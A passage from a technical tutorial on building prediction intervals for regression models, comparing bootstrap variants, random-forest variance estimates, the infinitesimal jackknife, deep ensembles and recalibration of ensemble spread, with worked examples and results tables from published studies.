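The interval between these percentiles is slightly too narrow in small samples. With 100 held-out errors, it runs from the 5th to the 95th smallest. A new error is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps around the sorted list, and 90 of the gaps lie inside the interval, so the coverage is 89.1% instead of 90%. With 20 errors, it is 18/21, or 86%.

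Randahl and colleagues tried the method on a random forest's predictions of county turnout in the 2016 US presidential election. They took the errors from half of the roughly 3,100 counties and tested the intervals on the other half. The 90% bootstrap intervals covered 90.7% of test counties and the Gaussian ones covered 91.1%, a difference of six counties. Over many random splits, the bootstrap intervals covered slightly too few counties and the Gaussian ones slightly too many.

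### Refitting on resampled cases

The case bootstrap, or pairs bootstrap, draws $n$ whole cases with replacement, refits the model on them and predicts at $x$. Repeating this $B$ times gives $B$ predictions. The method assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, but it doesn't assume that the noise variance is constant across inputs or that the model has the correct form.

Each refit has to repeat every step that used the data, including the choice of variables and tuning settings. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) does this for models that first compress many inputs into a few combined variables, recomputing the combinations in every refit.

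The spread of the refitted predictions measures model variance but not noise, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to use their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% prediction interval. Suppose the noise variance is 4, the model variance is 1 and there is no bias. The percentiles then lie about 1.96 below and above the prediction, while the error on a new case has standard deviation $\sqrt5=2.24$, so the interval covers only 62% of outcomes. If four times as much data cuts the model variance to 0.25, coverage falls to 37%, because the interval shrinks while the noise stays the same.

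Leaving out the model variance instead lowers coverage less here, to 92%. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023) corrects this kind of omission in time series by re-estimating the model on each artificial series.

### Refitting on rebuilt outcomes

The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs and generates new outcomes for them. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, set out the steps for a linear model:

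1. Fit the model, compute the training residuals and subtract their mean.
2. Give every training case a new outcome, its fitted value plus a residual drawn at random with replacement. Create an artificial new outcome at $x$ in the same way.
3. Refit the model on the rebuilt outcomes, predict at $x$, and record the artificial outcome minus this prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The 95% quantile of the absolute differences is the half-width of the interval around the original prediction.

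The recorded difference contains both noise from the drawn residual and model variance from the refit. But the method assumes that the fitted mean is correct and that the noise has the same distribution at every input. If prices are noisier for villas than for flats, step 2 will attach villa residuals to flats.

A variant called the wild bootstrap leaves each residual with its own case and multiplies it by a random number with mean zero and variance one. The estimate of model variance then reflects differences in noise variance between cases. The method still doesn't give the noise at a new input, which has no residual to reuse.

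Zhang and Politis also examined coverage given both the training set and the new input. They simulated linear models with Gaussian noise and, at a nominal coverage of 95%, compared training residuals with leave-one-out residuals, each of which comes from a model fitted without that case.

| Cases | Residuals | Lower quartile of coverage | Training sets with coverage of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
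| 100 | training | 91.0% | 23.6% |
| 100 | leave-one-out | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| 400 | training | 93.6% | 36.6% |
| 400 | leave-one-out | 94.6% | 64.2% |
| 1,600 | training | 94.3% | 42.6% |
| 1,600 | leave-one-out | 94.6% | 54.4% |

With training residuals, the share in the last column approaches only 50% as the sample grows. Coverage approaches 95%, but it stays below that level for about half of all training sets.

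A user who wants at least 95% coverage for most training sets must widen the interval. With Gaussian noise of known standard deviation $\sigma$, the required half-width is

$$\sigma\left(1.96+\tfrac12\times1.96\,h_0\,C\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the leverage term from the linear model and $C$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For success in 90% of training sets, $C=2.71$. With $h_0=0.1$, the half-width is $2.23\,\sigma$, compared with $2.06\,\sigma$ for the classical interval, which succeeds in about 68% of training sets. For other noise distributions, Zhang and Politis find the correction by resampling.

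### An interval around any regressor

For an arbitrary predictor, one can take the model variance from the case bootstrap and the noise from out-of-sample residuals:

1. Fit the learning method to all $n$ cases to get $\hat m$.
2. Compute residuals $r_1,\dots,r_n$ by ten-fold cross-validation, with mean $\bar r$ and variance $s^2$. For a forest, OOB residuals can replace them.
3. Draw $n$ cases with replacement and repeat the entire fitting procedure. Do this $B$ times, say 200, to get $\hat m_1,\dots,\hat m_B$. Let $\bar m(x)$ be their average prediction at $x$.
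4. For each training case, compute the variance of the predictions from the refits whose samples left it out. Average these variances over all cases and call the result $v$.
5. Shrink the residuals to $\tilde r_i=\bar r+\sqrt{1-v/s^2}\,(r_i-\bar r)$.
6. For each refit $b$, draw many shrunken residuals $\tilde r^*$ and compute
$$Y^*=\hat m(x)+\{\bar m(x)-\hat m_b(x)\}+\tilde r^*.$$
7. Use all the $Y^*$ values as the predictive distribution. Their $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles form the $1-\alpha$ prediction interval.

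Step 5 prevents double counting, because out-of-sample residuals already contain model error. In the example with noise variance 4 and model variance 1, their variance is 5. Adding the refits' variance without shrinking the residuals would give 6, and the nominal 95% interval would cover 96.8%. If $v$ exceeds $s^2$, the refits vary more than the total error, which suggests that the estimate of model variance has failed. Dropping the refits and adding the unshrunken residuals to the fixed prediction is then safer.

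The refits make the interval width depend on the input. If the noise variance is 4 everywhere and the model variance rises from 0.5 in dense regions to 3 in sparse ones, the 95% half-width should rise from 4.2 to 5.2. The algorithm can capture this change, but it assumes constant noise variance, since step 6 draws residuals from all inputs alike. The refits also take a lot of computation. For a forest of 500 trees, 200 refits require growing 100,000 trees.

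Several published methods account for both noise and estimation uncertainty. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* trains neural networks on bootstrap samples and estimates the noise variance from validation residuals. *Model Independent Prediction Intervals* adapts a bootstrap method for neural networks to random forests. The Python library `doubt` accepts any model with a `predict` method. It uses the .632+ estimate, a weighted average of training and out-of-sample error that gives more weight to the latter as overfitting increases.

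### Bias that resampling does not reveal

Refits on resampled cases share the original model's bias, so the spread of their predictions doesn't reflect it. The residual bootstrap can detect some of it. Suppose the true mean has a sharp peak at zero and falls by 1 per unit of distance on either side, and the model averages all outcomes within distance 1 of the input. At the peak, its prediction is 0.5 too low on average. The residual bootstrap uses the fitted curve, whose peak is already rounded, as the true mean. Averaging this curve again lowers the peak by only another 1/6, so the bootstrap estimate is a third of the actual bias.

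For a parabola, the same calculation recovers all the bias. This explains how the correction in *Bootstrap Bias Corrections for Ensemble Methods* can work, and why it may be incomplete where the mean changes abruptly.

An alternative is to fit a more flexible model than the one with the lowest prediction error. This reduces bias but increases variance, which the bootstrap can measure. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) does this by averaging over narrower neighbourhoods than would be best for point prediction, and reports better coverage in small samples.

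### Residuals shrunk by overfitting

Using training residuals is a bigger problem in the residual bootstrap than in the Gaussian method, because they also determine how much the refits vary. If the model fits every training outcome exactly, all residuals are zero and every rebuilt dataset equals the original. A deterministic learning method then gives the same fit each time, so the interval has zero width.

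Out-of-sample residuals avoid this collapse, but they don't remove bias in the fitted curve. For confidence intervals around a smooth curve, *Bootstrap confidence intervals in nonparametric regression without an additive model* reports that leave-one-out residuals correct only part of the undercoverage.

### Many predictors relative to cases

El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested both refitting methods on linear models with 500 cases and up to 250 predictors. Their intervals were for a single coefficient, not for new outcomes. Even with independent Gaussian inputs and noise, one method produced intervals that were too narrow and the other produced intervals that were too wide.

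Residual resampling gave intervals that were too narrow. In least squares, nominal 95% intervals missed the coefficient in 10–15% of simulations when the ratio of predictors to cases, $p/n$, was 0.3, and in about 20% when it was 0.5. Least squares shrinks the variance of training residuals by a factor of $1-p/n$, which would alone produce miss rates of 10% and 17%.

Case resampling gave intervals that were too wide. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, so a model with 250 predictors and 500 cases is fitted to about 316 distinct cases. When the ratio of predictors to cases, $p/n$, is above 0.63, least squares usually has no unique solution on the resampled data. Case resampling overstated the variance of the coefficient by a factor of about 1.3 at $p/n=0.3$ and about 3 at $p/n=0.5$, where the intervals were 80% wider than necessary and almost always contained the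 true value.

Both problems also affect prediction intervals. For least squares with Gaussian inputs and $p/n=0.5$, the model variance is about equal to the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so the total predictive variance is about $2\sigma^2$. Residual resampling estimates both parts at half their true size, and a nominal 95% interval covers 83%. Case resampling estimates the model variance at three times its true size, so even with the correct noise variance the estimated total is $4\sigma^2$ and the interval covers 99.4%.

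Dividing each training residual by $\sqrt{1-h_i}$, where $h_i$ is the case's leverage, corrects the residual bootstrap for least squares, but not for robust regression, which penalises large errors less severely. For robust regression, El Karoui and Purdom rescale leave-one-out residuals to match the estimated noise variance, and the resulting intervals cover slightly too often. They also correct the case bootstrap by making the random weights on the cases less variable, but the right adjustment depends on the distribution of the inputs. At $p/n=0.5$ the correct value of their tuning constant was 0.92, and using 0.95 made the variance about 30% too large.

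### Dependent data

Daily forecast errors often come in runs, because whatever raised sales on Monday still affects them on Tuesday. Drawing errors one at a time destroys this pattern. A single day's interval may still be adequate, but an interval for the weekly total will be too narrow. If successive errors have correlation 0.8 and the correlation decays geometrically, the standard deviation of a seven-day total is 2.1 times what independent errors would give. A nominal 95% interval built from independent draws would then contain the actual total only about 65% of the time.

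The block bootstrap resamples stretches of consecutive cases instead. A series of length $n$ contains $n-b+1$ overlapping blocks of length $b$. The method draws about $n/b$ of these with replacement, joins them end to end and refits the model. If the model uses earlier outcomes as inputs, those outcomes must be attached to each case before resampling, or the joins will create transitions that never happened.

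The method assumes that the behaviour of the series is stable and that values more than a block length apart are only weakly dependent. Short blocks separate too many neighbouring days, while long blocks leave few distinct blocks to draw from. For grouped data, such as patients within hospitals, the equivalent is to resample whole groups.

An autoregression predicts each value in a series from earlier ones. If it captures the dependence between values, its residuals are roughly independent and can be resampled individually. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* uses these residuals to build an artificial series one step at a time, re-estimates the model on that series and then forecasts. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions* gives algorithms for a wider range of models, using either training or out-of-sample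 residuals.

### Amazon's backtest residuals

In *Robust Nonparametric Distribution Forecast with Backtest-Based Bootstrap and Adaptive Residual Selection*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Amazon develop a version of the fixed-prediction method for business forecasts. They obtain the errors by backtesting, which means training the forecaster on the data up to each of a series of past dates and recording its errors on later data. For inputs unknown in advance, such as future prices, they can use past estimates or simulated values in the backtest, so that the errors also reflect uncertainty about those inputs.

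A selector then picks the errors most relevant to the new forecast. The user can write rules for this based on the variables most strongly associated with the errors, such as the forecast horizon. Alternatively, the user can train a decision tree to predict the errors from such variables, then draw from the errors that the tree groups with the new case. Selecting errors this way relaxes the assumption that every input has the same error distribution.

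The additive version adds a selected past error to the new forecast. The multiplicative version divides each past error by its forecast, then multiplies the new forecast by a selected ratio and adds the result. If the model forecast 50 units and the store sold 60, the error is 10 and the ratio is 0.2. For a new forecast of 200, the additive version gives 210 and the multiplicative version gives 240. The ratio is unstable when past forecasts are close to zero.

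Wang and colleagues tested the method on daily sales of 76 products from 2017 into 2021, forecasting up to 24 weeks ahead. For each quantile from 10% to 90%, they compared the share of outcomes that should fall below the forecast quantile with the share that did. The table gives the average absolute difference.

| Bootstrap method | Ridge regression | Support vector regression | Random forest | Neural network |
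|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training residuals | ≈0.10 | 0.195 | ≈0.21 | ≈0.18 |
| Fitted models | 0.095 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| Backtest, additive | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Backtest, multiplicative | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.048 |

A forecast that put all its probability on the true median would score 0.22. The random forest did barely better than that with training residuals, while multiplicative backtest errors reduced its score by 87%. The score doesn't measure sharpness, but the group reports that quantile loss and interval width led to consistent conclusions. The group reports no experiments with the selector switched off, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the selector and how much from using out-of-sample errors.

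The gains were smaller against models that already produce distributions. On hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, the group kept the median forecasts of several deep learning models and replaced the rest of their distributions with backtest errors. One of these models, DeepAR, requires the user to choose a family of output distributions. The additive method improved its calibration for five of the six families tried. The score fell from 0.162 to 0.116 with a Gaussian but rose from 0.138 to 0.157 with a gamma distribution.

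Backtest errors also show whether a model is consistently biased, because their median need not be zero. Using the median of the additive bootstrap distribution as a new point forecast reduced the random forest's mean absolute percentage error on product sales by 10%.

### Polynomial surrogates in 2026

Engineers often replace a slow simulator with a surrogate, a regression model fitted to a limited number of simulator runs. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret, 2026) compares intervals for surrogates that are sums of polynomial terms. The simulators are deterministic, so all error comes from the surrogate rather than from noise.

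The bootstrap intervals in this comparison are percentiles of the predictions from models refitted to resampled cases, with no residuals added. The other two methods are full conformal prediction, which tries values for the new outcome and keeps those that fit in with the training data, and the jackknife+, which combines leave-one-out predictions with their residuals.

One test function had three inputs, and the surrogate estimated 56 coefficients from 200 runs. The other described water flow through a borehole and had eight inputs, with 45 coefficients also estimated from 200 runs. Over 100 repetitions, both conformal methods came close to their target coverage on both functions. The bootstrap intervals were much too narrow, and their coverage fell well short of the target.

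Bias is a likely reason. A polynomial of limited degree can't match the simulator everywhere, and the refits share most of the misfit. With $p/n$ at 0.28 and 0.23, case resampling should, if anything, have overstated the model variance, but it still didn't make up the difference. The result is evidence against using refits alone, but it doesn't test intervals that also include out-of-sample residuals.

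Hatstatt and colleagues also tested sparse surrogates, which select a small set of terms, on only 40 runs. Bootstrap coverage varied widely from one training set to the next. The conformal intervals also fell short of the target coverage when the refits kept the terms selected on the original data. Selecting the terms again in each refit brought coverage close to the target, at least for these two functions. On a laptop, computing intervals for 1,000 new inputs took about 1 second or less with the jackknife+ and 6 to 7 seconds with full conformal prediction.

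The bootstrap did better at showing where the surrogate was inaccurate. Its interval widths had a positive rank correlation with the actual errors. Full conformal prediction's widths did too, though the correlation was usually weaker, and the jackknife+ widths had almost no correlation. An engineer deciding where to run the simulator next can rank inputs by bootstrap width, even though the intervals' coverage is wrong.

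## Disagreement within an ensemble, from the 1990s

A forest of 500 trees makes 500 predictions for each house but usually outputs only their mean. Ensembles like this became common after 1996, when Breiman introduced bagging, which averages models fitted to bootstrap samples. Many users treat the ensemble spread, the standard deviation of the members' predictions, as a measure of uncertainty because it needs no held-out data or extra fitting. If the trees' mean is 400 (thousand dollars) and their standard deviation is 35, this approach gives a nominal 95% prediction interval of 400 ± 69.

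### What the spread of the trees measures

In the running house example, the noise has a standard deviation of 30, the forest predicts 20 too low on average, and forests refitted to new training sets differ with a standard deviation of 10. With a tree spread of 35, four different quantities could pass for "the uncertainty of the forest":

| What varies | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Predictions of single trees in one forest | 35 |
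| Predictions of whole forests regrown on the same data | 35/√500 = 1.6 |
| Predictions of forests grown on new training sets | 10 |
| Error on a new sale | 37 |

A prediction interval must reflect the error on a new sale. The spread of the trees' predictions is close to that error here, but nothing in the algorithm makes them match.

O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, gives an exact formula for the variance of a forest's prediction. Fix the inputs of the training cases and let their outcomes and the random choices in the algorithm vary. With $B$ trees,

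$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat m(x)=\frac{\tau^2(x)}{B}+C(x),$$

where $\tau^2(x)$ is the expected variance among single trees grown on the same data and $C(x)$ is the covariance between two trees of the same forest. More trees shrink only the $\tau^2/B$ term. $C$ stays, because the trees all learn from the same outcomes and share whatever noise those contain. In a simulation with 400 cases and 10 inputs, O'Connell redrew the outcomes 300 times and found that the variance levelled off within 1.3% of a separate estimate of $C$.

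The variance of the error on a new outcome is $\sigma^2(x)+\tau^2(x)/B+C(x)$, and any bias adds its square to the mean squared error. The tree spread $\tau$ contributes only through $\tau^2(x)/B$, so it has little effect on the prediction error in a large forest. If $\tau$ still tracks the prediction error, it does so because both depend on the noise in the outcomes.

Similar splits raise $C$ in an ordinary forest because they make it more likely that the same case ends up in both trees' leaves. O'Connell attributes part of $C$ to trees that find similar splits even in non-overlapping samples, but this can't be right as stated, because two trees that learn from disjoint sets of cases with independent noise make independent predictions once the inputs and the division of the cases are fixed.

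### How leaf size sets the spread

Suppose the inputs carry no information, so every outcome is pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A tree with $k$ cases in each leaf predicts the mean of $k$ outcomes, which has variance $\sigma^2/k$. The forest's prediction is a weighted average $\sum_i w_iY_i$ of training outcomes, with variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$. If the splits don't depend on the outcomes, the expected variance of the trees around their own mean is the difference,

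$$\tau^2=\sigma^2\left(\frac1k-\sum_i w_i^2\right).$$

In a forest that spreads its weight over many cases, the sum is small and $\tau$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt k$. A user who takes $\pm1.96\,\tau$ as a 95% interval then gets the following:

| Cases per leaf | Tree spread | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00\,\sigma$ | 95% |
| 5 | $0.45\,\sigma$ | 62% |
| 25 | $0.20\,\sigma$ | 30% |
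| 100 | $0.10\,\sigma$ | 16% |

Splits in real trees depend on the outcomes, which pushes the leaf means apart and makes the spread somewhat larger than this. The spread still depends on leaf size, which matters in practice because software defaults differ. In regression, R's randomForest package stops splitting at about five cases, while Python's scikit-learn continues down to one. Switching packages can therefore change the spread a lot with little effect on the predictions.

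Even with one case per leaf, the interval is a little too narrow. If the forest spreads its weight evenly over ten cases, $\sum_i w_i^2=0.1$. The tree variance is then $0.9\,\sigma^2$, while the prediction error for a new outcome has variance $1.1\,\sigma^2$, so the nominal 95% interval covers 92% of new outcomes.

### Adding the variance inside the leaves

Averaging within a leaf hides the differences among its cases. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) includes those differences in the forest's predictive variance. It uses forests to predict how long a solver for a hard combinatorial problem will run, given the problem and the solver's settings. Such a forest can serve as a fast surrogate for the solver when an optimiser searches for good settings. The optimiser uses the variance to find settings worth trying because their runtime is still uncertain.

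Each leaf stores the variance of its training outcomes as well as their mean. At input $x$, tree $b$ then gives a mean $\mu_b$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$. Treating the forest as a mixture, in which one picks a tree at random and draws from its leaf, the law of total variance gives

$$v(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B\sigma_b^2+\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the forest's prediction. The variance within leaves comes first and the variance between trees second.

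In the pure-noise example, the expected variance within leaves is $\sigma^2(1-1/k)$. Adding the variance between trees gives $\sigma^2(1-\sum_i w_i^2)$, and the leaf size cancels. Larger leaves only shift variance from the between-tree term to the within-leaf term. The total equals $\sum_i w_i(Y_i-\bar\mu)^2$, the variance of the training outcomes under the forest's weights. Quantile regression forests use the same weights to estimate a whole distribution.

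The forests in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* had only ten trees, each grown on all the data with a random half of the input variables available at every split. The method raises any stored variance below 0.01 to that value, so that a leaf with very few cases doesn't produce a nearly certain prediction. It also places each split at a random point between two neighbouring input values, instead of halfway, so the variance changes smoothly with the input and grows with distance from the observed cases.

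This total can be too small because it leaves out the error of the forest's mean, which is why there is a minus sign where a prediction interval needs a plus. It can also be too large because it counts differences in the true mean among a leaf's cases as noise. For example, if prices contain no noise and rise steadily with floor area, and the trees use slightly smaller houses as often as slightly larger ones, the trees' errors cancel and the forest's prediction is correct, but $v(x)$ is still positive.

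### The infinitesimal jackknife

Other work estimates how much the forest's prediction would change with a new training set. Refitting the forest on resampled data would show this, but it takes a lot of computation. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, estimate the change from the existing trees, using two methods that Efron had developed for bagging. The infinitesimal jackknife needs less computation than the other method.

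Each tree's bootstrap sample contains case $i$ some number of times $N_i$, often 0, 1 or 2. If trees with more copies of a particular villa predict higher prices at $x$, the villa has influence on the prediction there. The infinitesimal jackknife measures this influence by a covariance across trees and adds up the squares:

$$\hat V(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}\big(N_i,\,t(x)\big)^2,$$

where $t(x)$ is a single tree's prediction.

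Suppose we replace the tree's prediction with the mean of the bootstrap sample, $t$. The covariance for case $i$ is then $(Y_i-\bar Y)/n$, and the sum of squares is $\frac1{n^2}\sum_i(Y_i-\bar Y)^2$, the squared standard error of a mean. With 100 house prices whose standard deviation is 60, the standard error is 6. The 95% interval is ±12 for the mean price but about ±118 for the price of the next house. For a forest, the infinitesimal jackknife likewise gives a confidence interval for the expected prediction, which includes neither the noise in a new outcome nor the forest's bias.

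Wager and colleagues show this with data on the fuel consumption of cars. They trained a forest on 314 cars and plotted its predictions for 78 others, with error bars of one standard error. Most bars did not reach the line where prediction equals observation, which they attribute to variation that the forest cannot predict from the inputs. The bars were still generally longer where the forest's errors were large. An exception was the 1982 Dodge Rampage, part passenger car and part truck. The forest predicted its mileage almost exactly, but with a standard error of 2 miles per gallon.

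The formula assumes infinitely many trees. With a finite number, chance covariances add about $n/B$ times the tree variance to the estimate. For 1,000 cases, 500 trees and a tree spread of 35, that is 2,450, while the true variance in the running example is 100. The estimated standard error would be about 50 instead of 10. Wager and colleagues subtract the expected excess,

$$\hat V_{\text{corrected}}=\hat V-\frac{n}{B^2}\sum_{b=1}^B\big(t_b(x)-\bar t(x)\big)^2,$$

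which reduces the number of trees needed from the order of $n^{1.5}$ to the order of $n$. The difference of two large numbers is still unstable in a small forest and can even be negative. The other method, the jackknife-after-bootstrap, compares the average of the trees that omit a case with the average of all trees, and needs 1.7 times as many trees for the same precision. Wager and colleagues present evidence that it errs upwards by about as much as the infinitesimal jackknife errs downwards, so that the mean of the two can be nearly unbiased.

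*Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) shows that, for a large class of forests, the predictions are consistent and the infinitesimal jackknife can estimate their variance.

To turn $\hat V(x)$ into a prediction variance, one can use $s^2-\bar V+\hat V(x)$, where $s^2$ is the OOB mean squared error and $\bar V$ is the average of $\hat V$ over the training inputs. Subtracting $\bar V$ avoids double counting, since $s^2$ already contains the average model variance. In the running example, $s^2$ is 1,400 and $\bar V$ is 100. At an unusual house with $\hat V(x)=400$, the variance rises to 1,700 and the standard deviation from 37 to 41. When noise and bias make up most of the error, even a fourfold increase in model variance has little effect on the interval.

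O'Connell estimates $C(x)$ by simulation instead, with the training inputs held fixed. He draws artificial outcomes from an estimated mean and variance at each training input, grows two forests on each artificial dataset, and computes the covariance of their predictions across datasets. Using two forests removes the excess due to a finite number of trees. In all 36 simulated settings with continuous outcomes, the average estimate was above the true $C$. Adding a separately estimated noise variance gives prediction intervals, which O'Connell reports reach their nominal coverage. With 150 artificial datasets, the method requires 300 additional forests, not counting those needed to estimate the mean and the noise.

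### Deep ensembles

Neural networks can supply the noise term themselves. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, each with two outputs: a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training minimises the average over cases of

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x)+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)},$$

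which is the log score of a Gaussian forecast up to a constant. A network can reduce the second term by stating a large variance where its errors are large, but it then pays for this in the first. Nix and Weigend had proposed such two-output networks in the 1990s, and the ensemble is the addition.

For $M$ networks, the combined mean and variance are

$$\mu_*(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\mu_m(x),\qquad \sigma_*^2(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sigma_m^2(x)+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2.$$

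This formula is the same as the forest's, except that learned variances replace the leaf variances. Suppose five networks predict 380, 390, 400, 410 and 420 for a house, each with a standard deviation of 30. The average variance is 900 and the variance of the means is 200, so the forecast is a Gaussian with mean 400 and variance 1,100, which is a standard deviation of about 33. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use this single Gaussian because its quantiles are easier to compute than those of the exact mixture of five Gaussians, which has a slightly different shape.

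All the networks train on the full dataset and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the cases. Training each network on a bootstrap sample made the results worse. The disagreement is therefore like the variance among trees grown on fixed data. If every starting point led to the same function, the networks would agree, even though a new training set might give a different function. The recommended ensemble size of five also gives only a rough measure of disagreement, because the sample variance of five Gaussian draws has a relative standard error of about 70%.

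Before the work of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, disagreement alone was a common measure of uncertainty. They tested it on 20 points from the curve $y=x^3$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. Disagreement among five networks trained on squared error captured the uncertainty less well than a network trained to predict a variance. An ensemble of such networks helped further, especially away from the data.

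Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles on ten public regression datasets with published results for Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions from one network while switching off random units. Deep ensembles had the better log score on eight datasets but the larger root mean squared error on eight, though many of the differences were small relative to their standard errors. On the energy dataset, deep ensembles had a log score of 1.38, against 1.99 for dropout, but a root mean squared error of 2.09, against 1.66. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the less accurate means to the training criterion, which gives less weight to a squared error where the predicted variance is high. They also note that this training can overfit. A network that fits its training outcomes too closely learns variances that are too small for new cases, the same problem that training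 residuals cause for a forest.

A deep ensemble isn't strictly a wrapper, because the networks need a second output and a different training criterion, but Besher and colleagues list it among the model-agnostic methods in their 2026 survey, with applications in healthcare and transport. In their experiments, no single approach to uncertainty was best across forecasting tasks, and the ranking of models depended on whether they were judged by calibration, sharpness, accuracy or computing time. Researchers still treat a learned variance as necessary. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Collaborative Filtering via Heteroscedastic Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on recommender systems, cites earlier evidence from computer vision that model uncertainty alone systematically understates the variance of the residuals.

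### Checking the spread against actual errors

Many existing ensembles have no variance output. The spread of their predictions may still be useful if it rises and falls with the size of the errors, since one can correct its scale afterwards. Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, using one synthetic dataset and nine from materials science.

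They made two checks on predictions for cases outside the training data. The first divides each residual by the ensemble spread for that case. If the spread is right, these ratios have a standard deviation of 1. A value of 2 means that errors are typically twice as large as the spread. The second sorts the cases into bins by spread and plots the root mean squared residual of each bin against the spread. If the spreads are right, the points fall on a line with slope 1 through the origin.

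To correct the spread $u(x)$, Palmer and colleagues replace it with $a\,u(x)+b$ and choose the two numbers by maximum likelihood, minimising

$$\sum_i\left[\log\big(a\,u(x_i)+b\big)^2+\frac{r_i^2}{\big(a\,u(x_i)+b\big)^2}\right]$$

over residuals $r_i$ from five-fold cross-validation, repeated four times. These residuals contain noise, bias and model variance, so the corrected spread estimates the total error even though the raw spread does not. The table shows both checks for a selection of their ensembles. The diffusion data are computed energy barriers for impurities in metals, and the perovskite data are computed stabilities of crystals.

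| Ensemble and data | SD of ratios, raw | SD of ratios, corrected | Slope, raw | Slope, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, synthetic | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Forest, diffusion | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| Forest, perovskite | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| Forest, thermal conductivity | 2.34 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian processes, diffusion | 2.18 | 0.96 | 1.78 | 0.91 |
| Neural networks, diffusion | 2.31 | 1.04 | 1.53 | 0.79 |
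| Ridge regressions, diffusion | 1.57 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The raw spread was too large for the three forests that Palmer and colleagues discuss in most detail. If the ratios were Gaussian, a nominal 95% interval would cover 99.6% of outcomes on the synthetic data. A spread that is too large is expected from trees with one-case leaves on data with little or no noise, because the errors of single trees partly cancel in the average. Across all ten datasets, however, the forests' raw spread was too large on four, all computer-generated, and too small on six, including the three datasets of laboratory measurements (on steel strength, thermal conductivity and superconductors). After correction, the standard deviation of the ratios was between 0.94 and 1.07 on every dataset.

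The forest for thermal conductivity had the most extreme ratios of error to spread, yet its fitted multiplier $a$ was only 1.04. Nearly all of the correction came from the added constant $b$. The trees probably agreed closely on some cases that they all predicted badly, and dividing those errors by a tiny spread produced huge ratios. A larger multiplier would have widened the other intervals unnecessarily.

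Gaussian process regression fits smooth functions, and 200 such models trained on bootstrap samples agreed too closely. With their raw spread, a nominal 95% interval would have about 63% coverage, and the correction roughly doubled the spread. A single Gaussian process also supplies its own standard deviation from Bayes' rule. On the diffusion data, the ratios for this built-in estimate had a standard deviation of 0.88, much closer to the ideal of 1 than the ensemble's 2.18. But the slope in the binned plot was only 0.11, rising to 0.28 after correction, so the estimate contained little information about which predictions were poor. The ensemble spread ordered the cases well, and two numbers can correct its scale.

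Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, shows the opposite problem. Correction brought the ratios close to 1 on average, but the slope stayed at 0.597. Most of a linear model's errors come from bias, because it can't fit a curved relationship. The 500 refits share that bias, so their spread doesn't reflect it, and rescaling the spread can't add the missing information. For the same reason, the correction failed when Palmer and colleagues left out whole groups of metals and predicted those.

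They also added Gaussian noise to the synthetic data. The next table gives the noise relative to the original outcomes and relative to the noisy outcomes, which is how $b$ is measured.

| Added noise (original SD = 1) | Noise (noisy SD = 1) | SD of ratios, raw | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
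| 0.3 | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 0.89 | 1.11 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

As the noise grows, $a$ falls to zero and $b$ rises roughly in proportion to the noise, so the corrected spread becomes the same for every case and the method reduces to the constant-variance Gaussian. This is correct here because the added noise had the same standard deviation at every input. The experiment doesn't show whether tree spread would follow noise that varies with the input. The ratio of 1.11 in the noisiest run matches the pure-noise formula for a forest that spreads its weight over about ten cases.

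At a noise level of 0.3, the raw ratios had a standard deviation of 1.02, close to the ideal value of 1. But the slope of the binned plot was 0.28, so cases with twice the spread had far less than twice the error. Someone who checked only the ratios would have accepted a forecast whose width was right on average but wrong for most individual cases. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* makes a similar point using standard deviations drawn at random. It criticises the usual definition of calibration in regression and proposes comparing error with predicted variance bin by bin.

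### Regressing on past errors in weather forecasting

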